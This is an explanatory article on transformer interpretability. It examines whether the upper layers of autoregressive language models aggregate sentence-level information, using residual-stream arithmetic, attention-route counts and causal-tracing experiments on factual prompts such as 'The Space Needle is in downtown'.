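# Information aggregation in the upper layers of autoregressive language models

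## How a prediction is formed, and three meanings of the claim

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A sampling rule picks one token, which is added to the text, and the step repeats. Most of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same structure. Smaller transformers have a few dozen layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Researchers often describe the lower layers as processing single words and short phrases, and the upper layers as combining information about the whole sentence. "Upper" here means roughly the last third of the layers. Sentence-level information is anything that depends on several words together, such as the sentiment of a text, its clause structure or the fact needed to complete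 it.

The description is plausible but ambiguous, and most experiments provide evidence about only one of its meanings. Telling these meanings apart requires some understanding of how the model forms a prediction.

### One prompt, layer by layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model that has learned the landmark's location continues with "Seattle". The paper's main test model is GPT-2 XL (2019), which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. If each word counts as one token, the prompt has six positions, although real tokenizers often split words.

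Each position starts as a vector, h_i(0), which encodes the token at position i and its place in the sequence. At this stage the vector at position 6 holds the word "downtown" and the fact that it comes sixth. It holds nothing about the Space Needle. Every layer l then adds two things to the vector at every position:

h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

Here h_i(l) is the hidden state, the vector for position i after layer l. a_i(l) is the output of the layer's attention step, and m_i(l) is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. GPT-2 computes the attention term before the MLP term. GPT-J, a 28-layer model, computes both from the same input, but the sum has the same form.

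Each layer only adds to the state, so the state at any depth is a running total. For GPT-2 XL, the final total at one position has 97 terms: the original embedding, 48 attention outputs and 48 MLP outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They chose the name over the usual "embedding" partly because they believed the stream at one position often carries information about other tokens. Each layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

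The MLP term at position 6 depends on the vector at position 6 and on nothing else. Whatever the MLPs know about cities, they can apply only to material that is already there. Attention is the step that brings material in from elsewhere. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three vectors from the state at every position: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position i gives to position j is

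A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d + M_ij)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at position i. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the choice of which position to copy from is separate from the choice of what to copy: queries and keys settle the one, the value and output matrices the other.

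M_ij in the formula is the causal mask. It equals zero when j is at or before i and minus infinity when j comes later, which makes the weight on every later position exactly zero. Information therefore moves only forward through the text. In the example, "The" draws only on itself in all 48 layers. "Needle" can draw on "The Space Needle", but its states would be the same however the sentence continued. Only "downtown" can draw on all six words.

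Within a forward pass, information also moves only upward through the layers. Attention in layer l reads the states from layer l−1, so each move from one position to another takes a layer, and the lower layers at "downtown" cannot use a result that first appears in an upper layer at "Needle". *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes the only way back down, which is for the model to emit a token that re-enters at the bottom as new input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this route carries at most about 17 bits per step. It plays no part in a single next-token prediction, because the model has not emitted anything yet.

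All of this holds for standard transformers. *Sightline* (2026) also describes attention as the only component that moves information between positions, but notes that some newer hybrid models replace part of the attention with state-space layers, which move information between positions too. Sliding-window layers differ less from the standard design, since they still use attention but give zero weight to everything outside a fixed window.

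### Why the last token's state can answer for the whole text

After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from one vector, the final hidden state at the last token of the prompt. That token's position is the prediction position, and in the example the token is "downtown". *VISIT* (2023) describes the remaining steps for GPT-2. The model normalises the vector, multiplies it by a decoding matrix, and applies a softmax to turn the resulting scores into probabilities. The decoding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the vector. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the rows stay fixed after training and only the vector changes with the text. So "Seattle" can get a higher probability than "Portland" here only if the vector at "downtown" has a larger dot product with the "Seattle" row.

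Without attention, a model could use only the current token to predict the next one. Elhage and colleagues considered a model with no layers, which embeds a token and decodes it straight away. The best such a model can do is learn which token most often follows the current one, so after "downtown" it would favour the same city in every text. Adding MLPs alone would not help, because they would still have only "downtown" to work on.

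Training penalises the model at every position for giving the actual next token a low probability. Since that probability depends on a single vector, the penalty falls when attention brings useful context into that vector. The vector at the last word of a sentence therefore comes to stand in for a summary of the sentence, as far as predicting the next token requires, although the training objective doesn't explicitly require one. How much of the text it draws on varies. Oh (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, split the final hidden state exactly into a contribution from each input token and measured how the next-word probability changed without each one. The most important contributions came from words that often occur with the predicted word, followed by those linked to it by grammatical dependency or coreference.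 A state can therefore be a good basis for predicting what follows the whole text while drawing heavily on one or two words of it.

### Three claims under one sentence

"Upper layers aggregate sentence-level information" can mean that the information is already at the prediction position when the upper layers begin (presence), that attention moves it there in the upper layers (transfer), or that upper-layer states represent the sentence better than lower-layer states do (quality).

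The presence claim needs the words "by the time the upper layers begin" because, for any prompt the model gets right by using its context, a presence claim about the top layer is almost trivially true. If a model answers "Seattle" because of the Space Needle, the top-layer state at "downtown" must reflect the Space Needle somehow, since the model decodes its answer from that state alone. The substantive question is whether the information arrived earlier. The transfer layer is the layer by which most of it has reached the prediction position, and the presence and transfer claims differ on whether that layer lies below the last third of the stack or inside it.

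The example shows that one of the claims can be true while another is false. In GPT-2 XL, the last third is layers 33 to 48. Suppose that attention around layer 20 copies the information the model has retrieved about the landmark from "Needle" to "downtown", and that the layers above 32 only sharpen the prediction. Then presence holds, but transfer fails because the copying happens before the last third. Quality may well fail too. By layer 48, the state at "downtown" has turned into a prediction of "Seattle", and it may closely resemble the final state of "The Seahawks play their home games in", a sentence about something else. A state from the middle of the stack could distinguish the two sentences better.

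Now suppose that "downtown" contains no information about the landmark until layer 37, when a few heads copy the answer to it. The transfer claim is then true, but the presence claim is false because the information had not arrived by layer 33. The quality claim could again be false, since the heads copied the name of a city, and an average of middle-layer states over all six positions might better indicate what the sentence is about.

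Quality can also hold without the other two. Suppose no attention head carries anything from "Needle" to "downtown", and the model wrongly names whichever city most often follows "downtown". The MLPs at "Needle" still add associations at each layer, such as a tower, an observation deck and Seattle. The average of the six states may then describe the sentence better at layer 40 than at layer 10, although the prediction position has received no information about the landmark. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of enrichment in GPT-2 and GPT-J, where the states at the subject's last token encode more words related to the subject over successive layers.

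Part of the confusion comes from the verb "aggregate", which describes what attention does in every layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, correctly lists aggregation across positions as one of the main functions of attention. In Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from 2023, information starts moving between positions almost immediately. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports an experiment on words that the tokenizer splits in two. Replacing only the layer 1 attention output at the second piece with the output from another word closed 53% of the gap between the two words, more than the same swap of any other single component. The effect was about eight times smaller for ordinary pairs of words, so it mostly reflects the assembly of words from their pieces. Still, it rules out the idea that lower layers process each token in isolation and mixing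 begins near the top.

### Where the idea came from

Two influential studies made different claims about the upper layers. In 2022, Meng and colleagues hypothesised from causal tracing experiments that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that the result is then "copied to the last token by attention at high layers". This is a transfer claim, limited to recalled facts in prompts that name a subject and are completed by one of its properties. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) qualified the first half of the hypothesis by finding that in Qwen-based models early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token. That finding does not settle where the copying to the prediction position takes place.

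The other source is *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024), a probing study of LLaMA 2 by Ju, Sun and colleagues. They studied facts supplied in the prompt rather than facts remembered from training, and reported that upper layers encode more of this context knowledge. They measured how well a classifier could extract the supplied fact from each layer, so the result is about whether the information is present. They also suggested that self-attention spreads the information to more and more tokens, which is a step towards a transfer claim, but acknowledged that this was speculation. Citing both papers for "upper layers aggregate" combines a hypothesis about copying with a measurement of content.

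### Which evidence can test which claim

A few things follow from the architecture without any experiment. For example, information from "Needle" must reach "downtown" through attention in some layer, but the architecture doesn't determine which one.

Restoration experiments, also called causal tracing, run the model on a damaged prompt and reset one hidden state to its undamaged value. If restoring the state at "downtown" after layer 30 brings "Seattle" back, that state already carried what the answer needed. This is evidence of presence in a stronger sense than a mere trace, because the rest of the model uses what the state holds. A single result doesn't show when the information arrived, but repeating the experiment at every layer narrows it down, since the effect at the prediction position should rise around the transfer layer.

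Attention knockout tests the transfer claim more directly by blocking one position from attending to others in chosen layers. Geva and colleagues say their method tests where critical information propagates, while causal tracing tests where it is located. Blocking attention from "downtown" to "Needle" in layers 33 to 48 should ruin the answer if the transfer happens there and have little effect if it happened earlier. However, blocking this direct link does not stop information from traveling indirectly, from "Needle" to "in" and then from "in" to "downtown". Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, intervened more broadly, replacing the states of all earlier tokens from a given layer on or skipping attention above it.

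Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from hidden states. They also test presence, but in a weaker sense, because a probe may extract information that the model never uses. Comparing probe results across layers gives evidence about quality too, though the results depend a good deal on the choice of task. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks, such as classification and clustering, and found that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly all of them. A next-token task could rank the same layers differently.

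The remaining tests examine what upper-layer states contain. The best known is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state to find the token it favours. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) applied it to GPT-2 and found that the correct next token typically emerged around the middle layers and became more probable in later ones. Such a test can show whether a state has turned into a prediction, which matters for the quality claim. But it cannot reliably show that information is absent, because a state at "downtown" may hold a good deal about the Space Needle in a form that the output layer does not decode as "Seattle".

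## What the architecture and the training objective already imply

Some findings cited as evidence about the upper layers would hold in any standard transformer, even one with random weights. A result is informative only if it goes beyond what the design already guarantees, so it helps to derive those guarantees first.

### The final state screens off everything else

The model computes its prediction only from the final state at the prediction position. Two prompts with the same final state there would therefore give every token the same probability, however different the prompts were. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) base their analysis of information loss on this fact in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*.

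The final-layer states at earlier positions don't affect the prediction, directly or indirectly, because the model decodes only the last position's final-layer state and each layer's attention reads only states from the layer below. In GPT-2 XL, overwriting the layer 48 state at "Needle" with random numbers would not change the probability of "Seattle" after "downtown". Overwriting the layer 47 state at "Needle" might change it, because attention in layer 48 reads that state.

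The screening-off holds only at the top layer. The prediction depends on the layer 20 states at all six positions, because the remaining 28 layers can still move information from the other positions to "downtown". The model can therefore answer correctly even if the layer 20 state at "downtown" contains nothing about the landmark.

Restoring the top-layer state at the prediction position must bring back all of the lost probability, so the architecture alone determines the last point of that position's restoration curve.

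*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves a stronger result, that different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last token, so the state identifies the whole prompt. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ at an earlier token, an attention head that attends almost entirely to that token can separate them. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of giving two prompts the same final state (a collision), and gradient descent with ordinary step sizes doesn't create one. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six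 models, with no collisions.

This argument doesn't distinguish the upper layers from the lower ones, because the construction needs only one attention layer and so should also cover the state after layer 1. In GPT-2 and Gemma-3 models, the smallest distances that Nikolaou and colleagues measured were far above their collision threshold across the layers. If "present" only meant that the state differs from one prompt to another, the whole text would be present at "downtown" almost from the start. The presence claim is interesting only if the information is in a form that later layers use or that a simple classifier can extract. A state can also identify a prompt in principle without offering a practical way to recover it. The reconstruction algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues and the method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) both need the states at every position, and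 Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

### Ten routes from the first token to the fourth

In a three-layer model reading a four-token text, information can travel from token 1 to position 4 by several routes. In each layer, the information either stays at its position in the residual stream or moves to a later position through attention. Four numbers describe each route: the starting position and the positions after layers 1, 2 and 3.

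| Layer of entry into position 4 | Routes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-4-4-4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1-1-4-4, 1-2-4-4, 1-3-4-4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1-1-1-4, 1-1-2-4, 1-1-3-4, 1-2-2-4, 1-2-3-4, 1-3-3-4 | 6 |

Information from token 1 that enters position 4 in layer 1 must come directly. Of the six routes that enter in layer 3, five pass through position 2, position 3 or both. The MLPs at those intermediate positions can process the information before attention moves it to position 4.

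The number of routes grows quickly with the number of layers. From "Needle" to "downtown" in GPT-2 XL there are also four positions, counting both ends, but 48 layers, which gives 19,600 routes. Of these, 13,616 (69%) enter "downtown" in layers 33 to 48, the last third of the layers. This concentration is not evidence for the transfer claim, because an untrained GPT-2 XL has the same routes, and a trained one could send nearly all the information along a single route that enters at layer 20.

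What matters is how much each route carries. Barbero and colleagues' 2024 paper gives an upper bound on how strongly the final state at the last position can respond to a small change in the embedding of token i:

sensitivity ≤ C · (sum over routes from i to n of the product of the step weights)

Here C is a constant, and a step's weight is its attention weight, rescaled for normalisation, plus one if the step stays at the same position. Moves therefore usually have much lower weights than stays. If, for illustration, every move has weight 0.1 and every stay has weight 1, then in the small example the three direct routes contribute 0.3 in total, the six routes with one relay contribute 0.06, and the route through both relays contributes 0.001. Together, the seven routes that use a relay contribute about a fifth as much as the three direct routes. Entry is also much more even across the three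 layers when measured by weight (0.1, 0.12 and 0.141) than by number of routes (one, three and six).

Attention weights in real models are far from uniform. In deriving the bound, Barbero and colleagues also treat these weights as independent of the input, whereas in a real model changing token 1 can change where later positions attend. Because the bound only limits how much information could get through, measuring how much does get through requires intervening on a trained model.

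### What training rewards before the last token

The loss at "Needle" depends only on how well the model predicts the next word, so it isn't obvious why training would make the state there a relay, holding information for use at "downtown".

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations for why a model computes features at one position that are needed at later ones. Under pre-caching, the model computes these features because they will be needed later, even if they are irrelevant to the current prediction. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best serve the current prediction are also the ones needed later, so the model provides them without any training pressure to do so.

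The training signal for pre-caching is easiest to see if each position i has its own copy of the weights, θ_i. The loss at position j, written ℓ_j, depends on the copies at positions 1 to j, and with the copies tied together again the total gradient is

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction. The terms with j > i adjust the computation at position i to reduce the loss at a later position, which encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues removed the j > i terms in a procedure they call myopic training. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, but their errors no longer affect what the earlier positions learn to compute.

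The first experiment used a task that calls for pre-caching. A two-layer model had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten inputs at random positions, and the current input everywhere else. An ordinary model computed sin(10x) for each input as it arrived, although the value was useless at that position. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

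The result was much weaker for language. For the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture, cross-entropy was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version in which no position could use information from any other reached only 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis, at least in a small model trained on sequences of 64 tokens. In Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models, so the GPT-2 figure is a poor guide to current models.

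Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify another source of such features, which they call circuit sharing. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that training favours at one position also tends to appear where it has no use. They also found that myopic training increased loss more than Wu and colleagues had reported. Tiny models trained on children's stories had a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical dependencies did about equally well in both kinds of model, apparently because simple syntax is useful for the prediction at the position where the model computes it. A feature tracking how far into the story a token came, however, depended partly on pre-caching.

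How far ahead a hidden state helps with prediction also varies with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the computation before the output mainly encoded the next few tokens on text from an artificial grammar, but also encoded positions further ahead on path-finding problems.

Both mechanisms let a model gather sentence-level information at some middle token, well before the prediction position and well below the upper layers. If it does, the information that later reaches the prediction position may already have been aggregated there.

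### Why the top layer leans towards the next token

The deeper a state is in the network, the fewer attention layers remain to carry its information to later positions. In GPT-2 XL, 28 attention layers can still read the state at "Needle" after layer 20, one can after layer 47, and none can after layer 48. The gradient that reaches a final-layer state therefore comes entirely from the prediction at its own position and has no pre-caching term.

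That gradient has a simple form. If x is the normalised final state, w_v is the decoding row for token v, and y is the token that actually comes next, then a step that reduces the loss pushes x in the direction

w_y − Σ_v p_v w_v

which is the correct token's row minus the average of all rows, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If the model gives "Seattle" 60% and "Portland" 40% when the text continues with "Seattle", the push is 0.4 times the difference between the "Seattle" row and the "Portland" row. Nothing in it rewards the state for recording that the sentence is about a tower, unless recording this changes the scores.

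Information that doesn't help the prediction can also make it worse. The vector has a limited number of dimensions, so leftover information about the sentence will often overlap with some decoding rows and raise the scores of irrelevant tokens. Normalisation also fixes the vector's length, so the leftover information takes up part of that length and shrinks the differences between scores. The training objective therefore favours suppressing a full summary of the sentence in the top layer.

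Information about earlier inputs can remain in the last hidden state despite this pressure. In the sine task, Wu and colleagues found it there in directions that the output layer ignored. Some next-token predictions also require a summary of the text. For example, to predict the next word well after "Overall, the reviewer's opinion was", a model needs a final state that reflects the sentiment of the whole review.

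Rofin and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account in a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Probes recovered the squares that affect the next legal moves better than the squares that don't, and the gap widened with depth. They suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that the deepest layers are more closely tied to the immediate prediction. Othello is very different from language, however, so direct tests of what upper-layer states contain are needed to determine whether those states have turned into predictions in language models.

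### Limits on mixing

If a whole text can influence the output only through one vector, some of its information may be lost. Barbero and colleagues (2024) prove one such loss, which they call representational collapse. They compare a sequence with a second one that repeats the last token once more. If positional information fades with distance, the final states of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. Attention weights sum to one, so one extra token in a long sequence changes the average very little.

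In Gemma 7B, a model from 2024, the difference between the states for two strings of ones approached the limits of numerical precision at about 50 digits. More varied digits delayed the collapse, and in a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the states apart. These results are consistent with the theorem that different prompts get different states, because two states can differ in exact arithmetic and still be too close for a low-precision model to distinguish. Nikolaou and colleagues name quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers to save computation, as an exception to their theorem.

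In the four-token example, tokens 1 to 4 have ten, six, three and one routes to position 4, so earlier tokens have more routes. Barbero and colleagues use this asymmetry to explain a result with Gemini 1.5. When asked for the last digit of a long run of ones ending in zero, the model began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did considerably better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit. The asymmetry doesn't fully explain how models handle ordinary text, because they often retrieve material near the end of a prompt well. Barbero and colleagues attribute this to a preference for recent tokens learned in training. Ordinary sentences are also short and varied compared with these strings, so collapse probably matters more for counting than for whether "downtown" can receive information from "Needle".

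Too much mixing is also a problem, because repeated averaging makes the states at different positions more alike, until little distinguishes them. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this explains attention sinks, a common pattern in which heads put most of their weight on the first token even if it only marks the start of the text. In a Gemma 7B head that they examined, the marker's value vector was very small, so attending to it added almost nothing to the residual stream. This lets a head leave a state nearly unchanged when it has nothing useful to copy.

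To test the idea, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the start marker. But removing the marker can also damage a model in other ways, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. In small models trained with a fixed marker, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Their evidence from training is more convincing. Among models of about 120 million parameters, attention sinks barely formed with a context of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer contexts, while validation losses stayed similar.

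The share of heads with a strong sink also rose with size in the LLaMA 3.1 family (2024), from 46% in the 32-layer 8B model to 78% in the 126-layer 405B model. Heads in the middle layers were noticeably more active than the rest. This is weak evidence against the transfer claim, since one would expect heads to be more active where most of the copying happens. But a few heads are enough to move an answer, and a count of active heads doesn't measure what information they carry.

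### A task with a known best algorithm

For natural text, nobody knows what the best possible prediction procedure would look like layer by layer. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using an artificial grammar. Each sentence starts from one hidden symbol, which expands into two or three symbols. Those expand in the same way, and after three rounds the result is a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens, with 1,872 possible tree shapes. The tokens don't reveal which symbols produced them. Three neighbouring tokens may form one phrase, or the first may end one phrase and the other two form the next.

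The task was to predict the last token from all the others. For a grammar of this kind, the inside-outside algorithm gives the exact probabilities. Its inside pass works upwards, from short stretches of text to long ones, and computes how probable each stretch would be if a given hidden symbol had produced it. Its outside pass works back down, combining each symbol with everything outside its stretch, which removes local readings that don't fit the rest of the sentence. At the missing token, the outside values O[z] give the prediction:

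p(last token = z) = O[z] / Σ_z′ O[z′]

Parley trained GPT-2-style models with 6 and 12 layers and tested them on sentences in which every symbol had expanded into three. Such sentences make up about one in 10,000 training sentences. Early in training, the models relied on the last few tokens, and only the first few layers improved the prediction. Later the models reached the optimal loss, and probes showed that the lower and upper layers had different roles. One probe used the state at token 9 to identify the high-level symbol behind the first nine tokens, and its accuracy levelled off by the middle layer in both models. Another used the state at the prediction position to predict the missing token, and its accuracy kept improving through the second half of the network.

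When every training sentence had the same tree shape, the higher layers of a 3-layer model did use wider context, much as popularly described. The best prediction using one level of the grammar was readable after layer 1, using two levels after layer 2, and using all three after layer 3. When tree shapes varied, no 3-layer model reached the optimum, even with greater width and long training, and Parley conjectures that four layers are the minimum. Whether higher layers use wider context seems to depend on whether the model must also resolve ambiguity.

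The trained models match the broad plan of the algorithm, up and then down, although decodable symbols do not prove that the models carry out its individual steps. The training set-up also differs importantly from a language model's, because Parley scored only the final prediction. Token 9 therefore had no next-token loss of its own, and its state was trained only to help the prediction at the last position. In ordinary language-model training, that state would also have to help predict the token that comes right after it.

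The results fit a model that assembles sentence structure at earlier positions by the middle layers and refines the prediction in the layers above. They don't show at which layer the information moves to the prediction position. The steady improvement there could come from attention in the upper half of the model bringing in more information from earlier positions, or from MLPs processing information that had already arrived. Blocking attention to earlier positions in those upper layers would distinguish the two.

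## Restoration experiments on factual prompts

For natural text, the hypothesis that attention copies recalled facts to the prediction position "at high layers" rests on an experiment in which Meng and colleagues corrupted a prompt and then restored its hidden states one at a time. The experiment gives fairly good evidence about what happens at the subject of the sentence. Its results at the prediction position are easy to overinterpret, because any transformer would produce part of them.

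### Three runs of one prompt

The experimenter runs GPT-2 XL three times on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the experimenter stores the hidden state at every position and layer. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" before the first layer and leaves those of "is in downtown" unchanged. The noise affects later positions through attention, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. The third run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but the experimenter replaces the hidden state at one position and layer with its stored clean value. The layers above then run as usual.

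Call the probability of the right answer P in the clean run, P* in the corrupted run, and P*(i, l) in the run that restores the state at position i after layer l. Then

total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of h_i(l) = P*(i, l) − P*

The total effect is how much probability the right answer loses when noise is added, and the indirect effect is how much of it returns when one state is restored. Several later studies divide the indirect effect by the total effect to get the share of lost probability recovered, which makes it easier to compare models that lose different amounts. The indirect effect can be negative if restoring one clean state among damaged ones makes the right answer even less likely.

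Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of GPT-2 XL's token embeddings and drew ten noise samples for each prompt. They chose 1,000 facts that the model already completes correctly, since there is no correct prediction to restore if the model doesn't know the fact. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

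### The early site and the late site

Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a grid of indirect effects. Averaged over the 1,000 facts, the grid has two regions where restoration works well. The early site is the subject's last token ("Needle") in the middle layers, where restoring a single state at layer 15 recovers 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss caused by the noise. The late site is the prediction position in the upper layers.

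Meng and colleagues also restored the attention and MLP outputs separately, to see which put the useful information into the state. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time.

| Restored to its clean value | Position | Gain (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, layer 15 | Subject's last token | 8.7 | 47% |
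| Ten MLP outputs, centred on layer 17 | Subject's last token | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs, best window | Subject's last token | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs, centred on layer 32 | Prediction position | 8.0 | 43% |
| Hidden state after the last layer | Prediction position | 18.6 | 100% |

The table numbers layers from 0, as the paper does. The 8.0 comes from the paper's appendix, where the late attention window raises the average probability to 16.5%.

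At the early site, the MLPs matter about four times as much as attention. A further experiment supports the idea that these MLPs help recall facts. Meng and colleagues restored a state at the subject's last token but kept the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states higher up kept most of theirs. A clean low-layer state apparently helps because the MLPs above it add something that higher-layer states already contain.

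At the late site attention dominates, and its best window recovers slightly more than the best MLP window at the early site. This is the part of the experiment that bears on the upper layers, but the attention window lies only partly within them. Counting from 1, as in the earlier sections, it covers layers 29 to 38 of GPT-2 XL's 48, and the last third of the model starts at layer 33. Six of the window's ten layers are therefore upper layers, and the average for the whole window doesn't show how much of the effect comes from those six.

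### Why a late site would appear in any model

Meng and colleagues call the strong states at the late site "unsurprising". To see why, suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.50.

The noise never touched "downtown". Restoring its embedding therefore replaces a vector with an identical copy, and the indirect effect is exactly 0. At the other end, restoring the top-layer state at "downtown" must bring back the full 0.50. Both values hold for every standard transformer, whether its attention copies the answer early, late or a little at a time. Here are two imaginary 48-layer models:

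| Layer after which the state at "downtown" is restored | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect in model A | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Indirect effect in model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

In model A, most of the information arrives between layers 16 and 24, and the upper layers receive almost nothing new. In model B, most of it arrives between layers 32 and 40. So presence holds in model A and transfer holds in model B. Yet a heatmap of either model would show a bright strip at the last token in the upper layers, which a reader could describe as a late site. They could distinguish the models only by the layers where the curve rises.

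The attention results are less trivial. Restoring all 48 attention outputs at "downtown", and no hidden states, would return every state there to its clean value, because the embedding is already clean and each MLP works only on the state at its own position. The prediction would then recover too, so the attention outputs at the prediction position must together account for the whole loss. But the architecture doesn't determine which layers account for most of it, so the peak around layer 32 is an empirical finding about GPT-2 XL. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in a footnote to *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, where they note that "unsurprising" fits the restoration of hidden states but not necessarily the restoration of attention.

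Even so, restoring an attention output doesn't show where its content came from. A head at "downtown" may copy from "Needle", or from "in", which received the information earlier. It may also attend partly to "downtown" itself and write back information that was already there.

### Plotting the subject and the prediction position together

The subject's curve also has fixed endpoints. Restoring the embeddings of all three subject tokens removes all the damage, so the indirect effect is the full 0.50. Restoring the subject's states after the last layer has an effect of 0, because no attention layer remains to move their information to the prediction position. From the embeddings to the last layer, the subject's curve must therefore fall from 0.50 to 0, while the curve for the prediction position rises from 0 to 0.50.

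Plotting both curves together shows roughly where the prediction position takes over from the subject, for example around layer 20 if they cross there. If both curves are low over a stretch of layers, the information is probably at another position in those layers, such as "in", or spread over several positions. If both are high, each of the two positions holds enough information for the answer.

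*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) includes a plot of this kind for LLaDA-8B, based on 194 facts. LLaDA-8B is a masked diffusion language model rather than an autoregressive one. It fills in masked tokens anywhere in a text, and every position attends in both directions. The counterpart of the prediction position is the masked slot where the answer belongs. Guo and colleagues replaced the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise, because mask tokens appeared throughout the model's training.

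Between layers 1 and 24 of the model's 32, restoring the subject's states recovered 70% to 90% of the lost probability, while restoring the state at the answer slot recovered almost nothing. Restoring the answer slot became the more effective of the two at about layers 25 to 28, and in the last few layers it necessarily recovered all of the lost probability. In Dream-7B, another diffusion model, the effect at the answer slot also stayed near zero for most of the network and rose only in the last few layers.

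A blocking experiment on 550 facts is consistent with the plot. Restoring the subject's states in layers 0 to 8 of LLaDA-8B recovered 95% of the loss. When Guo and colleagues repeated the restoration but held the subject's states in layers 18 to 25 at their corrupted values, the recovery fell to 2%. This suggests that the answer slot still collects information from the subject after layer 17, since otherwise corrupting the later states should have done little harm.

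In LLaDA-8B, the handoff therefore occurs within the last third of the layers, which is consistent with the transfer claim. These layer numbers can't be assumed to apply to GPT-2 or LLaMA, though. In a diffusion model, "Needle" can attend to "is in downtown", so its representation can reflect from the first layers that the sentence asks for a city. In an autoregressive model, "Needle" can't attend to later words, so the model has to select among the landmark's properties at a later position. Guo and colleagues also suggest that attention in both directions lets the handoff happen within a few layers instead of spreading over many. If they are right, the handoff should be more gradual in an autoregressive model.

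### Replications and exceptions

Meng and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-J and on GPT-NeoX, which has 44 layers and 20 billion parameters. In both models, MLPs played a large role at an early site, and attention again dominated at the prompt's last token. Attention modules with strong effects appeared in earlier layers in the largest model than in small versions of GPT-2. This may be partly because attention at the subject's last token had a more visible role in the first layers of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. If the shift to earlier layers also occurs at the prediction position, "upper" becomes a less accurate description as models grow.

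More recent models also show the two sites. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two autoregressive models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with two diffusion models of matching size, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. All four had an early site driven mainly by MLPs and a late, attention-dominated site in the upper layers at the answer position. Park and Jo say the late site is expected, for much the same reason Meng and colleagues gave. In Qwen and Dream, they also found a contribution from early attention layers but treat it as secondary to the MLPs. That ranking is slightly at odds with the 2025 finding that early attention contributes more than MLPs in Qwen-based models.

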